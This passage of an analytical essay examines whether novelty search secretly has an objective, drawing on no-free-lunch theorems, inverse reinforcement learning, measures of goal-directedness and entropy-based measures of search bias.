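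Lehman and Stanley ran a similar search as a control in their maze experiments. The program gave every network a random score and bred from the highest scorers, so selection did not depend on what the robots did. In 21 of 40 runs on the easier of two mazes, this search still produced a robot that reached the goal. Novelty search and the search that rewarded closeness to the goal each succeeded in all 40 runs. The successes under random selection must have come from other parts of the set-up, such as the small starting networks, the mutations and the sensors that tell each robot roughly where the goal is. The experiment did not include uniform sampling of networks, so it does not show that random selection beats chance.

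### From "biased" to "aimed"

People tend to suspect that a search that suits its problem well was designed to do so. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show the work of an intelligent agent), used this suspicion to argue against Darwinian evolution in a 2002 book also called *No Free Lunch*. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma about the function that gives each DNA sequence its fitness. If that function is a typical draw from all possible functions, evolution does no better than blind sampling and will almost certainly never produce a complex animal. If it is not typical, a designer must have set it up. The second half of the dilemma infers from evolution's bias towards complex organisms that someone aimed it at them. Dembski told critics that his main point was this "displacement"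 of the problem to an earlier stage, and that it did not depend on the no-free-lunch theorems. In *The Search for a Search*, he and Robert Marks argue that successful searches "do not emerge spontaneously" and must themselves be found by a search. But a search can come to suit a problem through causes that involve no search, as with the coin toss.

Häggström answers both halves of Dembski's argument. Changing one letter in the DNA of a healthy organism usually leaves it healthy, whereas under a typical random function the change would be as bad as assembling new DNA at random. Real fitness functions are therefore far from typical, and a process that makes small changes can exploit the difference. They don't need a designer either, because similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature. Wolpert, in a 2002 review preserved on a web forum as *Wolpert's review of NFL*, called Dembski's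 argument "written in jello", too imprecise for anyone to judge right or wrong. He also objected that species evolve together and so change the functions that other species are searching. Häggström thinks this objection fails, because a no-free-lunch theorem for coevolving species is easy to devise, and he relies instead on neighbouring DNA sequences having similar fitness. Critics of novelty search may share none of Dembski's views on biology, but they reason the same way if they infer a hidden objective merely from a search's success.

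### An objective without a bias

The reverse is also possible. For example, an experimenter could start each run by putting a robot in a random room in a ring of ten. The robot's program then picks one of the ten rooms with equal probability, stores its number as the goal, and moves the robot one room at a time by the shorter route until it arrives. If the way is blocked, the robot goes the other way.

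In any single run this robot has a selection rule, a score (the distance left to travel), an end state and a stored goal, but over many runs it has no bias. The start and the goal are random, so by symmetry the robot is equally likely to be in any room at each step. If someone else hid a prize in one of the rooms, the robot would find it no more often per pick than uniform sampling would.

We could instead measure each run separately, but only if we already know the goal, for instance by reading the robot's memory. When the stored goal is room 7, the robot always finishes in room 7, which is a bias of +0.9 if we count only where it finishes. Over many runs, the list of rooms where the robot finished would look like rolls of a fair ten-sided die.

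Interfering with the search is more informative than counting its outcomes. If we block the robot's way, it takes the other route to the same room, whereas a loaded die doesn't correct for being knocked as it lands. Correcting for interference is evidence of a score or a goal, and we can look for it without choosing a reference distribution.

The loaded die shows that a bias need not be an objective in any of the four stronger senses. A search can also have an objective without having an overall preference among outcomes, as the random-goal robot does. Defenders of novelty search therefore can't infer that it has no objective just because it favours no particular region.

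### Hill climbing and exhaustive enumeration

A search's bias can favour a different candidate from the one its objective ranks highest. Hill climbing, the simplest method that follows a score, starts at a random candidate and keeps moving to the best neighbour until no neighbour is better. Suppose six candidates stand in a row with scores of 2, 5, 3, 1, 0 and 9. The search finishes at the second candidate if it starts from any of the first four, and at the sixth if it starts from either of the last two. If every starting point is equally likely, the bias in where the search finishes is 4/6 − 1/6 = +0.5 towards the second candidate and 2/6 − 1/6 = +0.17 towards the sixth. Someone who inferred the objective from the most common outcome would wrongly conclude that the second candidate scores higher than the sixth.

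Exhaustive enumeration visits every candidate in a list exactly once, in order. A complete run has no bias, and what it finds doesn't affect where it looks next. Stopping halfway biases it heavily towards the first half of the list without adding a score or a goal. If the program also remembers the highest-scoring candidate so far, it has an objective in the sense that it selects what to report, but it still visits the same candidates in the same order.

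The table compares these procedures with novelty search.

| Procedure | Uneven outcomes | Selection rule | Score | Fixed end state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded die | yes | no | no | no | only if someone loaded it on purpose |
| Complete enumeration | no | no | no | no | the user's, if any |
| Hill climbing | usually | yes | yes, fixed | the peaks of the score | the user's |
| Random-goal robot | no | yes | yes, fixed within a run | yes, a new one each run | stored in the program |
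| Novelty search | yes | yes | yes, but it changes | no single behaviour | the experimenter's, used only to stop the search |

### Lehman and Stanley's defence

Lehman and Stanley list "novelty is itself an objective" among the common objections to their method. They answer that in evolutionary computation an objective has long meant a description of the areas of the search space where evolution should go. Novelty describes no such area. It is relative to the behaviours found so far, changes constantly, and is largely unrelated to the experimenter's task. They expect people to go on arguing about the word, but they think scientific language should make it easier to tell different incentives apart. In their view, calling them all objectives has made researchers overlook the alternatives.

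This is a good answer if it means that novelty search has no fixed end state. In hill climbing, a peak keeps its score however often the search reaches it, but in novelty search, a robot that stops in an unexplored corridor scores highly only until others have stopped there too.

Elsewhere, however, Lehman and Stanley themselves describe novelty as an objective. They write that the method explicitly maximises novelty, and they warn that the novelty metric needs careful thought because it "biases the search in a fundamentally different way than the fitness function". They write that their algorithm solves the harder maze almost every time "when finding novel behavior is the objective". They also suggest a combined search with two objectives, novelty and progress towards the goal. None of this contradicts their defence if we keep the senses of "objective" separate, but it makes "search without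 an objective" a misleading description for readers who take an objective to be a score.

Their statement that novelty favours no part of the search space is true of single behaviours but not of collections of them. Suppose robots can stop only along a 10-metre corridor, and a behaviour enters the archive only if it is more than 2 metres from every earlier entry. The archive can hold at most five entries, and these must be spread along most of the corridor. Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search attempts to find all possible behaviours over time. In a small, closed behaviour space, it therefore tends towards something like an end state of even coverage, whereas an unlimited space has no complete collection for it to approach.

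### Evolution and Picbreeder

Lehman and Stanley also count natural evolution as a search without an objective, because it has no final organism as its target. They reject the reply that its objective is reproduction, arguing that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than single cells, so what we call progress has made reproduction worse. This argument is less convincing, because an elephant competes with other elephants rather than with bacteria, and a slow-breeding animal can still leave more surviving offspring than its rivals. Selection can raise reproductive success within each way of life even though evolution as a whole has no particular organism as its target.

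Their other example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like from a set of variations. Visitors can publish a picture for others to evolve further. The site has produced recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, though the pictures they descended from mostly looked like something else. People who set out to evolve a particular kind of image often fail. Researchers made some of the finished pictures the explicit objective of an automated search that used the same algorithm and image encoding, but the search could not effectively evolve them again.

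Every visitor to Picbreeder has preferences, so a critic can fairly say that it is full of objectives. But those preferences differ from person to person, and no picture counts as the end of the process. So the conclusion that every useful search has an objective may be true of Picbreeder if an objective is a participant's goal, and false if it is an end state for the whole system.

### The experimenter's beliefs

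The maze experiments support Raisbeck and colleagues' objection that the results of novelty search depend on the beliefs of whoever chooses the behaviour descriptor. Lehman and Stanley explain that they recorded each robot's final position because what matters in a maze is reaching a certain place, however the robot gets there. They also advise experimenters to ignore differences in behaviour unrelated to the objective. Experimenters who follow this advice must know the objective and use it to decide what counts as new.

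The experimenter's goal therefore shapes the search, but this does not mean that the search is directed at the goal. Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search with a different descriptor, replacing the robot's final position with its final distance from the goal, which the ordinary search also used as its score. Novelty search rewarded unusual distances, whether long or short, while the ordinary search rewarded short ones. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs with the new descriptor, compared with 39 of 40 with final position, and the ordinary search succeeded in 3 of 40. Lehman and Stanley attribute novelty search's drop to the new descriptor treating robots in quite different parts of the maze as alike if they finish equally far from the goal. The same measurement can therefore be an objective or a descriptor, depending on how the search uses it.

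Raisbeck and colleagues classify novelty search as a method of exploration, by which they mean that it compares candidates by something other than expected reward. They don't claim that reward is its hidden objective.

To make novelty search less dependent on the experimenter, Raisbeck and colleagues consider a more general descriptor called primitive behaviour. It lists the action a candidate takes in each of a set of situations. The difference between two candidates is the sum of the differences between their actions, weighted by situation. This descriptor isn't fitted to any task, but somebody still has to choose the situations and the weights. Including every situation doesn't solve the problem, because two candidates could then count as different because of a situation that neither ever meets. Raisbeck and colleagues later develop a measure that avoids this. A descriptor can favour some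 behaviours over others even if nobody wants those behaviours. For example, an experimenter who picked the weights at random would still bias the search without having any goal in mind.

### Goals without a score

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) defend novelty search by trying to show that some goals can't be expressed as a score. They contrast a search that is pulled towards a final solution with one that is pushed away from places it has already visited. They argue that living things mostly have limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise, and that this difference matters mathematically.

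Suppose an animal needs as much food as it can get while keeping its average daily risk of death at or below 5%. Bold foraging brings 10 units of food at a risk of 10%, and cautious foraging brings 2 units at 4%. Cautious foraging is better, because bold foraging breaks the limit. Now suppose the animal rests on half of its days, with no food and no risk. Bold foraging on the other days averages 5 units at 5%, which is within the limit, and cautious foraging averages 1 unit at 2%, so bold foraging is now better. Giving each option a fixed score and maximising the average cannot represent what the animal needs, because adding the same amount of rest to both options could not reverse their order.

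The result separates goals from scores, but the search still has an objective, because getting food within a limit is a goal. Hamidi and Deacon don't want to abandon optimisation either. In their account, adaptation combines the pursuit of fitness with a separate process that generates variety.

They also discuss searches that apply only a survival test, in which every candidate that passes may reproduce. This test is easy to write as a score, with 1 for candidates that pass and 0 for the rest. But all survivors score 1, so the score cannot determine which of them the search should favour.

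## If every process maximises something, does the critique say anything?

Anyone can write a score after the fact for a survival test, or for any other process. If a robot has moved left, left and then right, the score can give one point for each move that matches this record and nothing for any other move. The robot has then maximised the score, with 3 points out of a possible 3. A constant score is even easier to write. If every move earns zero, every robot gets the highest possible total, whatever it does.

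The recipe works equally well for a falling stone, a loaded die or a search that reads candidates off a printed list. So if critics of novelty search mean only that it maximises some score, they are right, but the same is true of any process.

### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to infer goals from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns the behaviour that earns the most of some numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call a key difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. They suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible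 from worse alternatives. This excludes the constant score, which rates every behaviour equally. But if the reward can depend on the actions themselves, it doesn't exclude the score for matching the observed behaviour, because every other behaviour earns less.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because people often choose badly. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, so the agent's behaviour is π = p(R). Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

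Someone who always orders tea might like tea and choose well, hate tea and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and order it out of habit. Watching more orders won't show which is true, because all three explanations can fit everything the person would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch result is that, without an assumption about how well people plan, their behaviour doesn't rule out any preferences.

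The same trick turned up in a debate about advanced AI. "Coherence arguments" hold that an agent with consistent preferences should act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a score for outcomes. Some people concluded that advanced AI would therefore pursue goals. Rohin Shah objected in 2018, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but nobody would say that it wants to make them.

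The comment accepts this argument but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts also argues against Shah, and describes goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This description requires more than a score written after the fact, because the favoured outcomes must explain what the agent does in more than one situation.

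### A dilemma for the critic

The hidden-objective critique depends on what "objective" means. If it means any score that someone could write for a process, novelty search has an objective, but so does a stone. The critique then applies to everything, so it isn't an objection to novelty search in particular. If "objective" means something narrower, the critic has to show that novelty search has one in that sense.

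Lehman and Stanley deny only that novelty search has a final explicit objective. A score that somebody writes after the run is neither final nor explicit in the program, so it doesn't contradict them. Even the broad version would refute the stronger claim that no score could describe novelty search.

One way to give the critique content is to restrict what a score may depend on. Suppose a robot circles through three rooms for ever, although it could stop in any of them. If the score can depend on the robot's whole history, awarding a point for each move that continues the circle makes circling optimal. But if the score can depend only on which room the robot is in, circling is optimal only when all three rooms earn the same number of points, because otherwise the robot would do better to stay in the best one.

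This restriction removes most of the trivial scores, but it also removes the novelty score, which depends on history because a place's score falls once robots have stopped there. A defender could adopt the strict rule and make novelty search free of objectives by definition, while a critic could allow any dependence on history and give every process an objective again. The argument is only worth having under a rule that could allow the novelty score but exclude the score for matching a record.

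Such a rule might require the objective to be shorter to state than the behaviour it explains, to predict what the search does when the setting changes, to affect the results when someone changes it, or to limit what the search can ever find. A random walk, which moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbouring candidate, is a good comparison for novelty search because hardly anyone would say that the walk has an objective.

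### Is the objective shorter than the behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this idea into a calculation. They discuss three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler account. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

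In their test, an object moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. An "agent" description states that the object usually takes the best move towards one of the balloons, with some rate of error. A "device" description is a table of reactions to 24 situations, each of which combines the kind of cell in front of the object with its last move. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

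P(agent, given the moves) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions jointly assign to the observed moves, and D is the probability that the device descriptions assign to them. The table gives the negative natural logarithms of A and D for five behaviours. A lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
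| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, by a little |

For the random moves, the probability of a device is 0.92 and that of an agent is 0.08. Neither description is good, because giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every move would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which beats both. A score that rewards exactly those 100 moves would not help either. It has to list them at two bits each, which makes it as long as the record it is supposed to explain. The random walk therefore fails the condition, as it should.

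Novelty search seems to pass this test, because its score takes much less space to specify than a record of every parent the program selected in a long run. The score needs only a behaviour descriptor, a distance measure and the number of neighbours to compare.

A record of the run is a weak alternative to compare with a description in terms of goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity shows what happens with a stronger one, the shortest description of the behaviour. Any planner and reward that together produce a behaviour π also describe it, so the shortest description of π can never be much longer than the shortest description in terms of goals. Trivial accounts such as "do π and ignore the reward" or "take whichever action is rewarded, where only the actions in π are rewarded" are only a few instructions longer than the shortest description of π, so they are always among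 the simplest accounts available.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward R explain what someone does, so do the reversed reward and a planner that reverses whatever reward it is given before applying p. The second pair needs one or two extra instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic account of a person's preferences is longer than the trivial ones, because it would have to include details such as how far the last digits of people's social security numbers sway what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Like other measures of simplicity, theirs depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one.

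Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiment by limiting devices to small tables of reactions. If any program could count as a device, a device could contain a planner and a goal, and the device description would be only slightly longer than the agent description. They accept that whether something counts as an agent depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power, so they call their definition of agency relative. The program for novelty search is short and contains the score, so a description that mentions novelty is about as long as one that just lists the program's steps. By this condition, novelty search is a borderline case, like the thermostat.

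### Does it predict what happens when the setting changes?

A score for matching a record of a robot's first three moves can't be used to predict its fourth, or what it would do in another maze. Someone could extend the score to cover every maze, but only after finding out what the robot does in each. A genuine objective should let an observer predict behaviour nobody has seen yet.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a proposed goal predicts behaviour, compared with random guessing. For a single decision with n options, their measure is

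MEG = maximum over β of E[ln p(choice) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(choice) is the predicted probability that an agent pursuing the goal with competence β makes that choice, and E is the average over the choices the system actually makes. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and perfectly when β is infinite. Taking the maximum means a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing a goal.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction is also 80%, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because pursuit and avoidance count equally.

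The measure handles both trivial scores. A constant score makes every choice equally good, so its best prediction is random choice, and the measure gives every behaviour zero. The score for matching a record is harder to handle because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, any behaviour without randomness is maximally directed towards its own actions. They therefore measure goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up.

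A random walk scores zero for every goal because it chooses uniformly among the moves open to it, but it can still have a bias. In a row of four rooms, a walker that picks at random from the doors in its current room spends a third of its time in each middle room and a sixth in each end room, because the middle rooms have two doors instead of one.

Novelty search can score above zero. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses which of two robots will reproduce, and picks the more novel one 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for the mouse, it scores 0.19 for novelty. Now suppose the more novel robot is also nearer the maze's goal in three-quarters of the pairs, perhaps because the unexplored rooms lie in that direction. The program then picks the nearer robot 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) and scores about 0.05 for closeness to the goal. A critic with only these records could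 report weak evidence of a hidden objective.

An experimenter could correct the mistake by filling the archive beforehand with endings near the goal. If the search is for novelty, it should now avoid that area, and if it is really for the goal, it should go there anyway. We can expect it to stay away, given how the algorithm is defined. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem that using their measure may lead someone to attribute to a system a goal that merely coincides with its real one in the situations tested. They suggest that deliberately changing the system's situation may distinguish the two goals, but leave this to later work.

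Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran tests of this sort on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, which had to move through grids to a goal square. Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to performance, so the hypothesis that the model was heading for the goal square predicted its behaviour well. The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The goal square alone therefore doesn't account for everything the model does, and the researchers could find this out only by changing the grid.

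Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that never reaches a goal may not be pursuing it or may be unable to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these two cases by testing a model's abilities on subtasks and then measuring how far the model uses them on the whole task. Similarly, novelty search may stop finding new behaviours because the mutations no longer produce any for it to select.

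Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse running towards cheese may want that particular piece or any cheese, and it may want cheese now or also be willing to run for cheese it could eat only later. Each extra detail produces a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour, so in their view a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In Orseau and colleagues' results, for example, one object headed for one balloon and then switched to another. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49. When the agent could change goals occasionally, it scored 30.30, much better than the device description. Similarly, novelty search has to keep switching goals if only places count as goals, but it never switches if novelty counts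 as one.

Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is less damaging. If every path open to a mouse leads into a black hole, moving at random gets it there as well as any other behaviour, so everything it does scores zero on the measure. That score is reasonable, since MacDermott and colleagues describe the measure as evidence of goal-directedness, and nothing the mouse does in that situation could be evidence of a goal.

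The problem of detail remains for animals and trained networks, but it is less serious for novelty search, where the code shows which distances the program rewards. Broad objectives are hard to detect by this method even when they are real. MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a small grid from one square to as many as four, and the best behaviour for each target scored lower as the target grew. More behaviours reach a wide target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that anything was aiming for it. The same would apply to Hertzmann's "record a good song".

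### Does altering it alter the results?

Changing a score that exists only in an observer's notebook, such as the critic's score for the random walk, has no effect on the process. When the score is inside a program, we can easily test whether changing it affects the search, and Lehman and Stanley's maze results include two such tests. Novelty search succeeded far less often when they changed its descriptor to distance from the goal, and also when they replaced its scores with random numbers.

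The novelty score therefore passes the test, but closeness to the goal fails, at least in standard novelty search, because it plays no part in choosing parents and so there is nothing to alter. A critic can conclude that the search has an objective, but that objective is novelty, as Lehman and Stanley had already said.

As it stands, the condition is too easy to satisfy, since doubling the mutation rate or moving a wall would also change the results. The effect also has to match what the supposed objective rewards. If the program rewarded small distances between behaviours instead of large ones, we would expect robots to bunch together where others had already stopped. A higher mutation rate doesn't score anything, so there is no corresponding outcome to expect.

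Even this stricter version lets in some unlikely cases. A ball in a bowl rolls to the lowest point. Height is a simple score to state, and it predicts where the ball will settle in bowls nobody has tried. If someone reshapes the bowl, the ball settles at the new lowest point, as the score implies. A critic who is content with these conditions should accept that the ball has the objective of getting lower. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add a condition, for instance that the process compares several candidates and keeps some of them, which novelty search does and the ball doesn't.

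Trained networks also pose a practical difficulty, because they may contain no separate part that holds a goal. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that try to read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such work assumes goals can be listed and specified well enough to probe for. An experimenter who finds a representation of the goal square would also have to change it and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

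### Does it limit what the search can find?

People who worry about hidden objectives in open-ended systems often care most about this condition. A fixed rule for which candidates survive may permanently prevent some discoveries. For example, in the earlier row of six candidates, hill climbing could finish only at the second or the sixth, wherever it started.

But a search can have such limits without an objective. A bishop that moves at random on an empty chessboard will never reach half of the squares, because the rules of movement keep it on one colour. A random walk likewise can't leave the part of a search space that its steps connect, although if the space is finite, it will eventually reach every candidate in that part.

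An objective also need not limit where a process can end up. The robot that draws a random room as its goal pursues a definite goal on every run, yet it can end up in any of the ten rooms. Critics have good reason to care about the property this condition tests for, but that property is different from having an objective.

In novelty search, the walls, the sensors and the networks that mutation can build limit the search more firmly than the score does. If the descriptor is the robot's final position, a network that reaches a familiar spot by a new route gets no credit for the route. It may survive by luck, and its descendants may prove important, but the search does nothing to keep it. If mutation can turn any network into any other, no network is strictly out of reach, so the claim that the score limits "what can ever be found" is false when taken literally.

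In practice, searches don't run for ever. A search that makes a million picks from 2¹⁰⁰ candidates examines fewer than one in 10²⁴ of them, whatever rule it follows. A critic who says that a score keeps a search away from some outcome has to state how many picks the search gets, how small a chance counts as out of reach, and what the chance would have been under a different score.

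## How to measure whether a bias is narrow or broad

Comparing how much two scores rule out requires a measure of how many different outcomes each search works well for. Several such measures exist, and they can rank the same searches in opposite orders.

### Counting, entropy and divergence

Suppose a search has eight possible outcomes. Search A produces one outcome half the time and each of the other seven with probability 1/14. Search B produces each of four outcomes a quarter of the time and never produces the other four.

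The crudest measure counts the outcomes that a search can produce, which gives eight for A and four for B. It counts a one-in-a-trillion outcome the same as one that comes up constantly. Learning theorists have a similar measure for classifiers, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of data points that a learner can label in every possible way. A learner whose rules all have the form "tasty if hotter than some temperature" has a VC dimension of 1. It can label any single bowl either way, but it can't label the cooler of two bowls tasty and the hotter one not tasty. *The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off* (Lauw, Macias and colleagues, 2019) argues that the VC dimension applies only to classification and gives only a loose upper limit on a learner's flexibility.

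Entropy takes the probabilities into account:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the outcomes. Search A has an entropy of ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 14, or about 2.4 bits. Search B has 2 bits, and a uniform search over all eight has 3, the maximum. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it into an effective number of outcomes, about 5.3 for A and 4 for B. By this measure A is the broader search, despite its strong favourite.

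A related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares a search's distribution P with a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = P₁ log₂(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ log₂(P₂/Q₂) + …

If Q is uniform over the eight outcomes, the divergence is 3 − H, so it gives the same ranking as entropy (0.6 bits for A and 1 bit for B). But Q can be any distribution. Suppose half of all users want A's most likely outcome and the others want the remaining seven equally often. If Q matches that demand, A has a divergence of zero and uniform sampling has a divergence of 0.46 bits, so uniform sampling counts as the biased search.

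Swapping P and Q also changes the divergence. The divergence of the uniform distribution from A is 0.46 bits, but from B it is infinite, because B gives no probability to half of the outcomes. In the original order, the divergence stays finite even if a search never reaches some outcomes, but in the swapped order it becomes infinite.

Entropy and divergence both ignore how far apart outcomes are. Suppose the eight outcomes are spots a metre apart along a corridor. Search B has an entropy of 2 bits whether its four spots are the first four or every other one. The Wasserstein distance differs between these cases, because it is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. B is 2 metres from the uniform distribution if it covers the first four spots, and half a metre away if it covers alternate spots. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement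 Learning* (2026) describes a training method that uses a distance of this kind to push each policy away from its closest neighbour, much as novelty search does with behaviours. To use such a measure, somebody has to choose the distances between outcomes, a choice that the ugly duckling theorem makes unavoidable.

### Average and worst case

A third search, C, picks uniformly from seven of the eight outcomes and never produces the eighth. A search succeeds if it produces one particular outcome, the target, within ten independent picks. The table gives each search's chance of success, first averaged over the eight possible targets and then for the target it is least likely to produce.

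| Search | Entropy (bits) | Average chance | Worst chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 | 74% | 74% |
| A | 2.4 | 58% | 52% |
| B | 2.0 | 47% | 0% |
| C | 2.8 | 69% | 0% |

Search C beats A on entropy and on the average, but in the worst case it has no chance of success, compared with an even chance for A. An average can therefore hide a complete failure, while a worst case can depend entirely on a single target that nobody would ever want.

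A claim that one search is broader on average must also specify the number of picks, because the ranking can change with it. With one pick, every search has an average chance of success of 12.5%, as the conservation theorem requires. With two picks, B is slightly ahead of A on average (21.9% to 21.4%), because A repeats its most likely pick more often. By ten picks, A is ahead.

### The bias-expressivity trade-off

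Lauw and colleagues, whose co-authors include Montañez, connect entropy to the measure of bias towards a target. They take the distribution of a search's picks, average it over the information resources the search might receive, and call the entropy of the result "entropic expressivity". If Ω is the search space, their main bound is

expressivity ≤ log₂|Ω| − 2 × Bias²

where the bias can be towards any target. Search A has a bias of +0.375 towards its favourite, so its expressivity can be at most 2.72 bits.

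They also derive a sharper range. Let s be the chance that an average pick hits a target of k candidates. Then

h(s) ≤ expressivity ≤ s log₂(k/s) + (1 − s) log₂((|Ω| − k)/(1 − s))

where h(s) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability s. For A and its favourite, s is ½ and the range runs from 1 to 2.4 bits. A is at the top because it spreads the rest of its probability as evenly as possible. A search that split its picks between the favourite and one other outcome would have the same bias and be at the bottom.

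How much a bias limits a search's expressivity depends on the size of the target, although Lauw and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can be both highly biased and highly expressive. In a space of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, where the maximum expressivity is 100 bits, a search with a bias of +0.5 towards a single candidate can have at most about 51 bits. A search that always lands in one particular half of the space also has a bias of +0.5 towards that half, but it can have 99 bits, even though +0.5 is the maximum bias for a target of that size.

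A search can have no bias towards a particular target and still be narrow. Suppose a search over eight outcomes produces only two of them, equally often. It has no bias towards any target of four outcomes that includes exactly one of the two, yet its expressivity is only 1 bit.

Another of their theorems links a search's best and worst cases. If every target has the same size and takes up a share p of the space, then

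largest bias ≤ (1 − p)/p × size of the most negative bias

When the target is one outcome among eight, the multiplier is 7. Each of A's seven rarer outcomes has a bias of about −0.054, and seven times the size of that bias is 0.375, exactly A's bias towards its most likely outcome. Requiring that a search never do much worse than uniform sampling therefore also limits how much better it can do. The limit is strict only for large targets, since the multiplier for a single candidate in a space of a million is 999,999.

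Bias towards a stated target is also practical to estimate. Under a sampling bound in the same paper, 738 independently drawn information resources are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the search space. Entropy is much harder to estimate in a large space because any practical sample misses nearly all of the candidates.

A more basic problem with expressivity as a measure of flexibility is that uniform random sampling gets the highest possible value. Lauw and colleagues want to capture how much an algorithm changes its output in response to new data, but random sampling doesn't respond to data. In the earlier example with ten boxes, if the notes name all the boxes equally often, a searcher who always follows the note has an expressivity of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and so does one who ignores the note and opens a box at random.

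We can distinguish the two searchers by subtracting the entropy that remains in each one's choice once we know the note. The first searcher's choice is then certain, which gives 3.3 − 0 = 3.3 bits. The second searcher's choice is as random as before, which gives 3.3 − 3.3 = 0 bits. This difference is the mutual information between the note and the choice, and it is high only when the choice varies widely and the note determines it.

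### Training an agent without a reward

Some reinforcement-learning researchers train agents to maximise mutual information before giving them any task. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), which has the subtitle "Learning Skills without a Reward Function", describes a well-known method. The agent learns a set of policies, or "skills", that it may need later. It has to behave so that an observer could tell from the states it visits which skill it is using. If z is the skill and s the state, the main quantity it maximises is

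I(s; z) = H(s) − H(s given z)

*UpSkill* (2026) applies the idea to language models' answers and describes two resulting pressures. The skills together have to cover more of the space, and each skill has to behave consistently.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked what unsupervised training prepares an agent for. They represented each policy by the share of time it spends in each state.

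For a small example, imagine a robot in a building with three rooms. At every step it presses one of three buttons, which moves it to a room at random with these probabilities, wherever it is now:

| Button | Left room | Middle room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Whatever rule the robot uses to choose buttons, the way it divides its time in the long run is a weighted average of the three rows. Plotted as points, the possible divisions fill a triangle with the rows at its corners. For any reward that depends only on the room, at least one corner is a best policy.

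Mutual information is highest, at 0.8 bits, when the robot learns two skills, "always press 1" and "always press 2", and uses them equally often. It never learns "always press 3". Mutual information equals the average divergence of the skills from their overall average, so training keeps only the policies farthest from that average. Here the average is 40% left, 20% middle and 40% right. The first two policies each diverge from it by 0.8 bits, and "always press 3" diverges by only 0.15.

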